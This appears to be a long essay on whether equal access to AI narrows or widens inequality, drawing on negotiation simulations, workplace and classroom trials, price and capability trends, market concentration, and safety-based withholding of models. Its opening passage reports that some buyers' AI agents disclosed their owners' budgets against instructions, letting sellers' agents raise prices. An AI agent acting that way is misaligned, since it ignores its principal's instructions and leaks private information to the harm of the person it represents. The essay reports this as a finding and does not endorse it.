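This makes it harder to defend a deal by saying that both sides agreed to it. We usually think a buyer's agreement counts even if she doesn't know how good the seller's lawyer is, but she does need a fair idea of the risks, and delegating to an agent adds some. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) points out that someone who delegates a dispute or a sale hands over private information, a stake in the outcome and the authority to bind them. In the simulated market of Zhu, Sun and colleagues, some buyers' agents revealed the buyers' budgets early, despite instructions to avoid it. Sellers' agents then based their prices on those budgets, sometimes going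 above the normal retail price. Agreeing to let an agent bargain does not amount to agreeing to that disclosure or to a price based on it.

People can have a complaint without knowing it. If a shop's till overcharges everyone by a few pence, it wrongs the customers before anybody checks a receipt. But customers who notice nothing don't switch suppliers or sue, so competition puts little pressure on companies that sell poor agents. This is a particular problem for people who would leave access to AI to the market. Shahidi and colleagues expect that even telling consumers when agents are likely to fail will be hard.

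A government that guaranteed people an AI agent couldn't rely on satisfaction surveys, because people might be content with bad deals. It would have to run the same negotiations with weaker and stronger models and compare the results, as Anthropic did. Publishing the difference in money would let people judge whether a better plan was worth its price and see how much they could lose to an opponent who had one.

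Another proposal is to give agents credentials so that each deals only with agents of similar capability. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses this proposal but expects no easy solution. Credentials could protect a tenant with a cheap agent from a landlord with an expensive one, but she might then have nobody to negotiate with unless the law required the landlord to use an agent no better than hers. The paper leaves open whether inequality between agents is worse than existing inequalities, and argues that agents could reduce the power online platforms have over their users.

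AI can also uncover losses that people had missed. David learned that he had been overpaying only because he challenged a small rent increase. If his landlord had not raised the rent, he might have kept overpaying.

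## Whether equal access narrows or widens gaps between users

David won his case partly because he knew to look up similar flats and ask an AI model to build an argument from them. A tenant who asked the same model a vaguer question might have got a letter that didn't help. But someone who writes badly may gain more from the model than a confident writer, who could have managed without it. The same model can narrow the gap between two people, widen it, or leave one of them worse off than before, and researchers have found examples of all three.

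### When AI supplies a missing skill

Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support workers whose employer gave them an AI assistant that suggested replies. Leigh (2026) recounts in *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital* that the workers solved 15% more problems an hour on average, and those with less skill or experience solved about 30% more. The most experienced workers gained little, but someone two months into the job did about as well with the assistant as someone with over six months' experience did without it. The assistant was trained on past conversations, including those of the company's best workers, so beginners could pick up their methods from its suggestions.

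*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) reports that other experiments found the same pattern. Some measured gains in standard deviations, which compare a change with the normal spread of scores. For example, a gain of 0.26 standard deviations takes someone from the middle of a group to about the 60th percentile.

| Experiment | People using AI | Average effect | Who gained more |
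|---|---|---|---|
| Noy and Zhang | 444 professionals doing writing tasks | Quality up 0.45 standard deviations, time down 0.83 | People who wrote worse without AI |
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues | 758 management consultants | 12.2% more tasks, finished 25.1% faster | The weaker half (43%, against 17% for the stronger half) |
| Cui and colleagues | 4,867 software developers | 26% more tasks | Less experienced developers |

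These experiments used models much weaker than those of late 2026, and people did the work themselves with the model's help.

Cruces and colleagues ran a newer trial of the same kind in late 2025, with 1,174 Argentine adults. Each participant got an email from an imaginary boss, studied several sources of information and wrote a reply that diagnosed a business problem and proposed a solution. A random subset could use an assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. More educated participants outscored less educated ones by 0.55 standard deviations without the assistant but by only 0.14 with it, so AI closed about three-quarters of the gap. Chat records showed that the better-educated group still used the assistant somewhat more effectively, for example by writing more detailed prompts.

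A marking scale can make a gap look smaller than it is, because someone near the top mark has little room to improve. This probably wasn't the main reason the gap looked smaller here, since scores still varied a good deal among people with AI. A bigger limitation is that everyone received a well-defined problem with all the information they needed, while outside an experiment people often have to notice the problem first.

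Gaps can also narrow because the best performers get worse. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, found signs that AI can disrupt how top workers do their jobs. To that extent, the narrowing is levelling down, and it may also harm those workers' customers.

### When the result depends on judgement

In a five-month experiment with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs, Otis, Clarke and colleagues gave some of them, chosen at random, an AI business adviser that ran on GPT-4 (*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*). On average, the adviser had no detectable effect on revenue or profit. But entrepreneurs whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse with it, while those whose businesses had been doing well may have done more than 15% better.

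Both groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, and the difference seems to have come from which suggestions they followed. An adviser might suggest that a shopkeeper cut her prices, advertise and stock a new product. If her shop is already full of customers, cutting prices will only lose her money, and she has to see that for herself. The trial suggests that free advice can hurt, though the estimates for the two groups are less certain than the difference between them.

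Cruces and colleagues mention two other studies in which stronger users gained more. In a university debating competition, AI helped the stronger debaters most. In a study of more than 160,000 software developers, mainly the experienced ones gained, the opposite of what Cui and colleagues found. Cui's experiments are better evidence of cause and effect, because experienced developers who take up AI may differ from other developers in ways the data don't capture. But the larger data set covers work the developers chose for themselves, where judgement about what to do matters more.

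The economist Glenn Loury (2026) sets out the disagreement in an essay for the website UnHerd. If AI substitutes for human intelligence, it does work that used to require clever people, and they earn less of a premium. He compares this to spectacles, which stopped poor eyesight from shutting people out of skilled work. If AI complements human intelligence, clever people get more from it than others do, and small differences in ability can produce large differences in income, as they do among singers. Loury expects AI to be mainly a complement in the near to medium term, and so to increase inequality before it spreads more evenly.

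Most experiments on assisted work count against that forecast, since the weaker workers gained most. But Loury's argument is about knowing when to rely on the machine and when to question it. His example is a junior analyst who gets a polished financial report from an AI system and can't tell that its assumptions make no sense. People learn this judgement from good schools, stable homes and experienced colleagues, which a subscription doesn't provide. The Kenyan result fits his view better than the customer-support result does, perhaps because a support worker finds out within minutes whether a suggestion worked.

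### AI tutors in classrooms

Schools are a good place to test equal access because they can give every pupil the same system. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 pupils in 12 schools in Sierra Leone. Teachers in half the maths classes in each school and year group, chosen at random, used Gemini in two of their four weekly lessons for eight weeks, with two pupils to a device. An outside organisation set the tests. The Gemini classes gained 0.26 standard deviations more than the others, which Google equates to more than a year of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries.

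Pupils who started out stronger gained most. Google estimates that a pupil who began one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45 standard deviations, while a pupil who began one below gained about 0.06, so the gap between them grew by nearly 0.4. Google suspects that lower motivation and weaker computer and reading skills held the weaker pupils back.

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed 18 Tennessee middle schools for two years. Pupils who were behind in maths already had daily remedial sessions. Randomly chosen year groups spent these sessions on Khan Academy, a maths practice website, with its AI tutor Khanmigo, which gives hints but not answers. The other year groups kept their usual remedial lessons. The Khan Academy groups gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year more than the others. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*,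 Sal Khan prefers the estimate for a pupil who took part for a full year, 0.14.

Oreopoulos and Low note that practice on the same website without AI produces similar gains, so the tutor may have added little. Almost every pupil tried it, but the median pupil wrote to it on only a third of practice days and in 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Use was this low even though the tutor was free, the sessions were on the timetable and a teacher was there to help. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat, an education news site, that the technology was ready for a keen student, but that "most students don't use it that way". The programme was still good value at about $15 a pupil each year. The best one-to-one human tutoring adds about a third of a standard deviation but often costs several thousand dollars.

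The most worrying result comes from the University of Maryland, which wanted to test its AI assistant before offering it to all 40,000 students. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, reports that Jing Liu randomly assigned 15 of 30 instructors to add the assistant to their courses in autumn 2025. It ran on GPT-4o and drew on materials that the instructors selected. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, compares sections of the same course and finds that final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower with the assistant. Across all the courses they were 0.29 lower, a less certain result. Students with access also participated much less in online discussions, assignments and quizzes. The estimated loss for students who were the first in their family to go to university was more than twice that for others.

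Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, doubts that the assistant caused the loss. Only about 15% of the students who could use it ever did, and about 40% of those had a single session. If all the harm fell on users, they would have lost about 2.5 standard deviations on average, enough to take a middling student almost to the bottom of the class. The assistant may have affected students who never opened it, for instance by making AI seem acceptable for coursework. But with 15 instructors on each side, the grades may also have differed because of how the instructors taught and marked. The trial is weak evidence that AI tutors harm students, but it is fairly good evidence that access alone leads few students to use one.

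*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better result from a larger trial. Instructors designed AI tools for their own courses, such as coaching agents and role-playing exercises. The trial enrolled 7,200 students in 55 classes, and the researchers randomly chose which classes got the tools first. Scores in supervised exams rose by about 0.3 standard deviations. The researchers excluded classes whose exams students could have taken with AI. They hadn't planned this rule in advance, but it is sensible. However, a higher average doesn't necessarily mean a smaller gap. One instructor said that "some people used it a lot, while the rest used it once".

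### Losing the practice

A student who lets AI solve the problems may hand in better work but learn less. Oreopoulos and Low cite an experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse on later exams taken without it. A version that gave only guidance avoided this harm. If weaker students are more tempted to ask for answers, equal access could close the gap in homework but widen it in exams.

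Other trials, by contrast, suggest that AI can help students learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay. Those with ordinary AI tools scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on tests taken without AI, and still scored higher a week later. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, tested 334 university students and found that unrestricted access to an AI tutor worked better than requiring them to read on their own first.

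Cruces and colleagues also tested their participants right after the task, without the assistant. People who had used it did no worse than the others, and the less educated users did slightly better, by 0.17 standard deviations, though they still trailed the better-educated users by 0.20. Heavy use of the assistant produced good replies whether or not people put in much effort themselves, but only those who also worked hard did much better on the test.

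These tests took place minutes or weeks after people used AI, so they can't measure the effects of years of use. There is even less evidence on schoolchildren. Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026), in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, found strong causal evidence in only 20 of more than 800 papers, and the effects on work done without AI were mixed.

Dependence matters for justice even if people's skills never decline. In the Argentine trial, most of the less educated group's gains depended on having the assistant. If a government gave them one for a year and then stopped, as Malta may, much of the old gap would probably come back, and anyone who had taken a harder job because they had the assistant might lose that job. An experienced worker who lost the same assistant would usually lose less.

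### When agents do whole tasks

The trials of assisted work do not show what will happen when an agent does the whole job. In Project Deal, where agents bargained on their own, the choice of model mattered more than the instructions their owners gave them. If the same holds for other tasks, people with the same agent might get similar results regardless of their own skill.

Inequality could still rise before it falls. Cruces and colleagues describe a model by Benzell and Myers in which inequality needn't move steadily in one direction as AI improves. To illustrate, suppose that a report's value is the quality of its draft multiplied by the quality of the judgement behind it. An expert scores 10 on both and a novice scores 5 on both.

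| What the AI does | Expert's report | Novice's report | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 × 10 = 100 | 5 × 5 = 25 | 75 | 4 |
| Drafts as well as the expert | 10 × 10 = 100 | 10 × 5 = 50 | 50 | 2 |
| Drafts four times as well as the expert | 40 × 10 = 400 | 40 × 5 = 200 | 200 | 2 |
| Also judges as well as the expert | 40 × 10 = 400 | 40 × 10 = 400 | 0 | 1 |

The first improvement narrows the gap by either measure. The second leaves both people's judgement unchanged but makes good judgement worth more, so the difference grows to 200 while the ratio stays at 2. The gap closes only when the AI can also do the judging. Different jobs will reach the last row at different times. An agent may already handle an ordinary rent appeal as well for a novice as for an expert, while a small business owner in Nairobi still needs to be able to tell which parts of an AI's advice apply.

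Even in the last row, people would differ in how many tasks they could take on. A consultant with many clients can keep twenty agents busy, while a novice may have work for only one. Their reports would be equally good, but the consultant would sell twenty times as many.

### Who collects the gains

Michele Loi made a similar point about enhancement in 2015, in the Hastings Center's *Cognition Enhancement and Technological Unemployment*. Some philosophers, including Buchanan and Sandberg, had said that cognitive enhancers wouldn't make injustice worse if they were cheap and available to all. Loi replied that computers had become cheap too, and inequality had grown anyway. Computers made highly specialised people much more productive and took over routine office work, pushing other workers towards low-paid jobs such as cleaning and preparing food, where computers helped little.

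Suppose ten paralegals each handle ten cases a month, and AI then lets each of them handle a hundred. The firm now needs only one of them unless it finds more cases. If cheaper legal help triples demand, three keep their jobs and the other seven lose theirs, even though all ten have the same access to the system. Loi thought that displaced workers would find new jobs only if higher productivity made the economy grow, and that growth might stall if too many people had lost good wages and had less to spend.

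It is unclear whether AI has begun to do this. Leigh, an economist and Australian politician, cites American payroll data as tentative evidence that hiring of young people has slowed in jobs exposed to AI. Other researchers blame working from home, which makes new staff harder to train. In Denmark, the firms that adopted chatbots didn't drive the fall in early-career jobs.

Leigh's main worry is the division between workers and owners. He thinks AI may make wages more equal, as junior accountants catch up with senior ones, while making incomes overall less equal. For example, a firm might pay two workers 40 and 60 and leave its owner a profit of 20. With AI, the workers do almost equally good work and earn 48 and 52, and the profit rises to 60. The gap in pay shrinks from 20 to 4, but the owner's share of the total grows from a sixth to more than a third. Leigh also notes that many firms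 rent their AI from a small number of companies, so part of the profit may go to those companies' shareholders.

How much the owner keeps depends on competition and on how easily workers can move, so these numbers are only one possibility. Giving both workers a better model wouldn't change the division, but higher wages, taxes on profits or wider ownership of shares could.

### What a policy of equal access would leave undone

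Giving everyone the same system would help most with tasks like those in the customer-support and Argentine experiments, where the problem is clear and weaker users mainly lack the skill to solve it. Filling in a form and replying to a routine letter are often tasks of this kind. For other tasks, a government would also have to pay for help in using the system, or for systems that take less skill to use.

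Trials suggest that advising students on how to learn with AI and building guidance into the software can both work. At a Chilean university, Gallegos found that advice on how to learn with a course assistant raised final-exam scores by 0.21 standard deviations and the chance of passing by 12 percentage points. Adoption of the assistant mattered less. In Taipei, software chose each student's next programming exercise based on how the student worked with a chatbot. AEI's *AI works in education when it makes learning harder not easier* reports that scores in a handwritten exam rose by 0.15 standard deviations, with the largest gains for beginners, who didn't have to know what to practise next.

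A tenants' service could follow the Taipei design by asking, without waiting for a question, for the date of the notice, the size of the flat and photographs of any damp. It could then look up comparable rents and tell the tenant whether an appeal was worth making. This would help the neighbour with the free chatbot much more than a stronger model with an empty text box. Human helpers could reach people who wouldn't start at all, though they may not be enough on their own. Oreopoulos and Low cite a trial in American elementary schools in which human tutors got children to use a reading program more, but the children's reading did not improve.

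A monthly allowance like the one Frazier proposes would nominally give Maria and a far more experienced restaurant owner the same access, but Maria might also need an adviser.

Before offering a system to everyone, a government could test it on a few hundred people and report the results separately for those who started with the least skill. In Kenya, the average alone would have been misleading, because it showed no effect while the weakest businesses were losing money. If a public assistant had the same problem, the government could withhold the harmful kind of advice, or have a person check it, and keep the rest.

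## Whether early advantages compound or fade

A public assistant that passes such a test may still run on an older model than the landlord's agent. Whether that matters in ten years depends on two opposing trends. Any given level of AI performance gets cheaper very quickly, but the best models keep improving. A person's access lag is the time between when the first users get a capability and when that person can use it.

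### Prices fall while the frontier moves

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five standard AI tests fell about 13-fold a year. The tests cover mathematics, science and games of skill. At that rate, work that costs $200 today would cost about $15 in a year and about $1.20 in two. In January 2025, an OpenAI model could score 75% on an exam in PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

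The price of a capability falls about 75-fold a year when it is new, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability, until rivals match it. The rapid early decline helps latecomers, since the newest capabilities are the ones they lack. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate of five- to tenfold a year. Even at fivefold, the $200 job would cost $40 after one year and $8 after two.

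Test scores are an imperfect guide to what people pay for finished work, because people still have to check that work. Nils Lehr, commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, also pointed out that investors have been covering AI companies' losses. If investors are subsidizing some of the fall in price, prices could stop falling or rise again when they want their money back.

The best evidence on how fast the frontier moves comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. It measures a model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks that the model completes half the time, based on how long they take skilled humans. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that on METR's largely software tasks, time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. The best public models now reach about 27 hours,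 so somebody a year behind would have an agent that reaches about 2.7 hours. If both keep growing at this rate, in another year the figures will be 270 and 27 hours, so the person behind will have gained tenfold but will still be behind by a factor of ten.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous analyst reran the calculation while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, though a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves wrong by a factor of 2.3. A 10% error in the doubling time would put the twelve-month gap between 8-fold and 13-fold.

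A lag of twelve months is realistic for someone with a good gaming computer and the skill to set up a model on it. Epoch AI, the research group that published Roodman and Bye's estimate, found in 2025 that the best open models able to run on a single consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less.

### A gap in task length is not a gap in income

A tenfold gap in task length may reflect a large difference in ability at one point on the scale and a small one at another. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 of the tasks and found that progress from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI systems than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI capability has equal-sized steps like those on a thermometer.

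How much the gap matters also depends on the task. If an appeal against a rent increase would take a skilled person two hours, an agent with a 2.7-hour time horizon can often do it, and one with a 27-hour horizon will do it more reliably. The newer agent's advantage is much larger on a two-day job, such as comparing every lease in a large building. A tenant with the older agent could split that job into short pieces and check each one, but she would need the time to do so.

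METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a small pilot, tested how much a better model speeds people up. Participants were randomly assigned either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6 and had eight hours of their own working time to make a piece of AI training software run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

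A speed-up of 1.8 on one task produces a smaller gain over a whole job. Suppose a consultant spends half of a 40-hour week on such tasks. They now take her 11 hours instead of 20, so she finishes the week's work in 31 hours, and her output per hour rises by about 29%. Her income may rise by less, because clients will expect lower fees once other consultants have the same model. Some of the extra output may also be worth little, which is why METR (2026) surveyed people who use AI at work about gains in speed and gains in value separately.

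Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks that charts of task length badly overstate what AI can do at work. He reports that forecasts built on METR's data imply tasks 33 times as long as OpenAI's models manage on its staff's real work, and 41 times as long as Google's do, when both must succeed 80% of the time. Task length on OpenAI's real work also grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted. If Naam is right, being a year behind matters less in practice than a tenfold gap suggests. Models also fell short in other tests of real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard that it expects of employees. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026),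 METR's staff judged none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful, although the newest models came close to the required standard.

### Two firms that start equal

A small difference in growth can matter more than a large difference in ability if the difference in growth lasts. Suppose two firms have equal earnings that grow by 5% a year, and better AI raises one firm's growth to 8%. After *n* years that firm earns (1.08/1.05)ⁿ times as much as the other, or 1.33 times as much after ten years and 1.76 times after twenty. If the second firm gets equally useful AI after two years and also grows at 8% from then on, the ratio stays at 1.06.

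| Years before the second firm catches up in growth | First firm's income in year 20 | Second firm's income in year 20 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $4.66m | $4.41m | 1.06 |
| 5 | $4.66m | $4.05m | 1.15 |
| 10 | $4.66m | $3.52m | 1.33 |
| Never | $4.66m | $2.65m | 1.76 |

Whether the relative gap stays bounded therefore depends on how long the advantage lasts. Even when the ratio between the firms is constant, the difference in money grows as both firms grow. With a two-year advantage, the difference is about $64,000 when the second firm's growth rate catches up and about $255,000 in year 20.

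With AI, the second firm may always have the models the first firm had two years earlier. Whether the ratio stays at 1.06 then depends on why AI raised growth. If an agent that handles invoices saves a firm the same amount whenever the firm gets it, the second firm follows the first one's path two years later and the gap is bounded. But if the first firm grew by winning contracts from the second, the second will not win them back with a two-year-old model. A lag that never closes then has the same effect as a permanent difference in growth, and the last row of the table applies.

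The calculation also assumes that the second firm survives. A builder that loses every tender for two years may go bankrupt, and a rival that wins a ten-year maintenance contract in that time keeps it even after everyone has the same software.

### Reinvested profits and private data

A firm that earns more from AI can spend the extra profit on more AI. Its growth rate is roughly the share of profit it reinvests multiplied by the return on its investments. If it reinvests half its profit, a 10% return gives growth of about 5% a year, and a 16% return gives about 8%. To keep growing at 8%, it has to keep finding investments that return 16%. Once rivals have similar agents, they will cut their prices to win customers, and the return will fall back. An early advantage therefore compounds most while others can't get the technology or can't pay for enough of it.

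The OpenAI researchers who use coding agents most run up bills of as much as $23,000 a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). One day's bill at that rate would buy a $100 monthly plan for 19 years. But a firm's spending on agents doesn't show how much it gains from them. OpenAI's agents finish 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and fail 75% of complex coding tasks involving the specialised software that runs its models.

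The clearest evidence on returns to adopting firms predates chatbots. A 2024 study by the economist Tania Babina and colleagues found that American firms that hired more AI specialists in the 2010s later grew faster in sales and employment. The growth was concentrated among firms that were already large, as we would expect if firms reinvested their gains. The pattern may not carry over to chatbots, because firms that hire specialists differ in other ways and buying a subscription is much easier than building an AI department. Evidence since then is mixed. Anthropic's staff sold more as agents spread, but the Kenyan entrepreneurs gained nothing on average from their AI adviser.

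Private data can also make a lead last. A letting company that has handled 100,000 conversations with tenants can train its agent on which offers they accept, which a landlord with three flats can't do. The customer-support assistant that helped beginners most had learned in the same way from its company's own best workers. This advantage weakens because an agent learns much less from the hundred-thousandth conversation than from the hundredth, and because each new general model can do more without private data. A firm's records are most valuable where they contain information that no public source does, such as how a particular tenant has negotiated.

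### AI that improves AI

AI companies have their own feedback loop because they can use their models to build better ones. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its staff added eight times as much code a day as they did between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), who works at METR but was giving his own opinion, estimated how much this raises each researcher's output. If researchers used to spend half their time on code and AI has sped up nothing else, their output is multiplied by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. AI may write longer or less useful code than people do, so Kwa's best guess is about 2.5.

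Research needs researchers and chips for experiments. In one formula, which Kwa borrows from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, the speed of research is proportional to researchers' output to the power 0.55, so 2.8 times the output makes research about 1.8 times as fast. Eight times as much code therefore produces less than twice the progress, because something that AI has not sped up limits the gain at each step.

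METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had access to the company's internal evidence and reached a similar figure. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI itself is probably responsible for most of the increase. METR saw no strong diminishing returns. Outsiders can't check this well, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Kahn's *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents do three days of work for each day that a researcher does. OpenAI, in *Research acceleration* (2026), expects overall progress to lag behind such measures.

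The faster AI improves, the further behind a fixed delay in access leaves people. If the doubling time for the length of tasks agents can handle fell from 3.6 months to 1.8, somebody a year behind would have an agent that could handle tasks only a hundredth as long as those at the frontier, instead of a tenth. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research into three links: better AI does more research work, more research work adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. He thinks the first link is much stronger than he expected, but that a shortage of computing power for experiments could still weaken the second. Only a few companies can run this loop, so it is more likely to widen the gap between them and all their customers than the gap between a landlord and a tenant. It can also help people with less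 access, since some of the research goes into making models cheaper to run.

### Locked-in customers and concentrated markets

Customers can be slow to leave a supplier even when a better one appears. A property firm that has connected an AI agent to its accounts, leases and repair records would need weeks to move. Martindale (2026) observes in *The price of AI is crashing* that falling prices weaken this lock-in. Suppose moving costs the firm $5,000 and its present supplier charges $2,000 a month. If a rival offers the same service for $150 a month, the firm recovers the cost of moving in under three months. If the rival were only a tenth cheaper, that would take more than two years. Lock-in therefore depends on suppliers' prices staying close together, which they may do if every supplier cuts its prices at once.

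The larger risk is that few suppliers remain. *Concentrating intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2025) finds significant economies of scale and scope in the market for general-purpose AI models. A company pays for training once, however many people use the model. If training costs $1 billion, that is $100 per customer for a company with 10 million customers but only $10 for one with 100 million, so the larger company can charge less and attract still more customers. Economies of scope arise because the same model can draft leases, write software and answer medical questions. Korinek and Vipra therefore see a risk that the market will tip, meaning one or a few companies will win nearly all of it.

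They also worry about vertical integration, in which one company controls several stages of a product's production. According to Economic Policy's *AI monopolies*, a summary of an earlier draft, model developers have strong incentives to combine with suppliers of chips and data and with makers of consumer products. A company that sold both office software and the AI inside it could make a rival's agent awkward to use in that software.

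The market did not look like a monopoly when Korinek and Vipra wrote their paper. In a post for the Institute for New Economic Thinking (INET), Korinek counted at least 14 companies competing at the frontier in October 2024. *Korinek & Vipra — Concentrating Intelligence*, a wiki page on the paper, lists two more pieces of its evidence against concentration: companies were setting prices close to cost, and one new entrant had reached the top in 17 months. But the cost of entry has risen steeply since. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Investors will fund a promising rival, as they funded Anthropic, but fewer of them can provide that much money.

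Market concentration matters to the neighbour with the free chatbot because falling prices have depended on rivals matching each other's cuts. Two or three companies with no serious challengers could continue making models cheaper to run and keep the savings. A competition authority could watch for this by tracking what customers pay for last year's level of performance. If that price stopped falling while chips and software kept improving, the authority would have good reason to investigate.

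### What lets followers catch up

Competition and cheap copies have so far kept most leads in AI short. Open models that run on a home computer limit what anyone can charge for year-old abilities. Mid-priced models deliver 90% of the capability of the top models at a sixth of the cost, according to Martindale (2026), *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold*.

Most users would lose little by taking that offer. In the contest for a prize worth 100, a person whose AI let her perform 90% as well as her rival would win 47 on average instead of 50. However, nobody knows whether 90% of the capability produces 90% of the performance, for the reason Lewis gives. In the bargaining experiments, the side with the smaller model lost 7 to 10 points. A large firm bidding for a large contract might well pay six times as much to avoid that loss, but the higher price would not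 be worth it for a tenant contesting $24 a month.

An early lead becomes less valuable as others catch up, even if the leader stays ahead. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) had AI agents trade in simulated markets, each with its own information about what an asset was worth. An agent's profits rose with its own capability but fell as the average capability of the group increased. The same would probably happen to a landlord with the only good agent in the city. He would earn less from it each year as tenants and other landlords got good agents of their own, even though his had not become worse.

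Diminishing returns slow some leaders too. A landlord who has already found the best rent for every flat gains little from a more capable AI agent, since there are only so many flats. Reinvestment, private data and AI research face a similar limit unless the leader can expand into new work. Large firms are better at expanding than small ones, and AI that makes expansion easier would weaken this limit.

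### When a temporary inequality is tolerable

People who appeal to falling prices can say that unequal access is temporary. This reply, like the rest of their argument, works better for absolute benefits than for positional ones. But even when the benefit is absolute, waiting a year for help with hospital letters may matter a great deal if one of them was about a tumour.

When people compete, those who always get new AI models later than others can spend their whole lives struggling to keep up. Some egalitarians compare whole lives, so they can accept an inequality that evens out as people take turns being ahead. The philosopher Dennis McKerlie doubted this view, and asked whether a society of lords and peasants would be just if they regularly changed places. With AI, people may not take turns at all. The same people wait for each new model because the lag depends on money, language and skill,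 which change slowly.

A short lag can also do harm that outlasts it. Philip Oreopoulos, Till von Wachter and Andrew Heisz found that Canadians who left university during a recession at first earned about 9% less than those who graduated in better times, and the gap took about ten years to disappear. An applicant who loses a first job to somebody with a better agent could also earn less for years, even after getting the same agent. The graduates' loss did fade, which suggests that early setbacks don't always compound, but nobody repays the lost income when agents become cheaper. Some gains from a temporary lead don't fade at all. If landlords use better agents to win a change in housing law, the law stays in force after tenants catch up.

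A defender of temporary inequality therefore has to show that the lag is short for the people it affects and that they can recover what they lose in the meantime. The first condition probably holds for an American choosing between a free plan and a $20 one, but it fails for the nearly four billion people who, by Microsoft's count, lack the basics needed to use AI, because their wait has no fixed end. If AI adds even a little to growth in richer countries while they wait, they are like the firm that never catches up.

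## Whether safety can justify keeping the strongest systems from most people

Developers and governments hold back some AI systems, usually because they think the systems are too dangerous to share. Unlike most lags in access that come from poverty, missing infrastructure or neglected languages, the resulting lag is intended, and falling prices can't end it. Whether it is unjust depends on how good the reason is, who judges that reason and what the people left out get in return.

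### Ways of holding systems back

A developer can sell most customers a model with some of its abilities blocked. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model at the same price, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable's safeguards flag risky questions about cybersecurity and biology, and pass many of them to a less capable model. Mythos answers more of them, but only for security and biomedical customers whom Anthropic has vetted. Most other work is unaffected. Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3% on one set of scientific tasks, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

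Anthropic describes Fable as available to all users, but only its paid subscription plans include it. People who use the free chatbot therefore go without Fable because of its price, not safety.

Companies also use models internally before releasing them, or without ever releasing them. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appear to have been used inside their companies before their public release, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025). In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 researchers gave a clear opinion on what companies would do with models capable of AI research. Half expected companies to keep them internal, and only a fifth expected public release. One thought a company would use its largest model to train cheaper ones for sale, partly because rivals could copy a model they had access to.

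Before a launch, developers often lend a model to chosen customers, officials and commentators. Ethan Mollick, a business professor with a popular newsletter, used GPT-5 before its release in August 2025 and published his impressions when it came out. Early access of a few days matters little to most people, but it matters more when a few large firms get a powerful system months early. In spring 2026, Anthropic let partners including Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia and Apple use a model called Mythos Preview for defensive security work under a programme called Project Glasswing, according to The Star's *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (2026).

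Governments restrict access too. In June an order from the US Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all users worldwide, according to Quartz (2026). The department then let roughly 100 approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to partners vetted by the government after officials pressed it to delay a wider launch.

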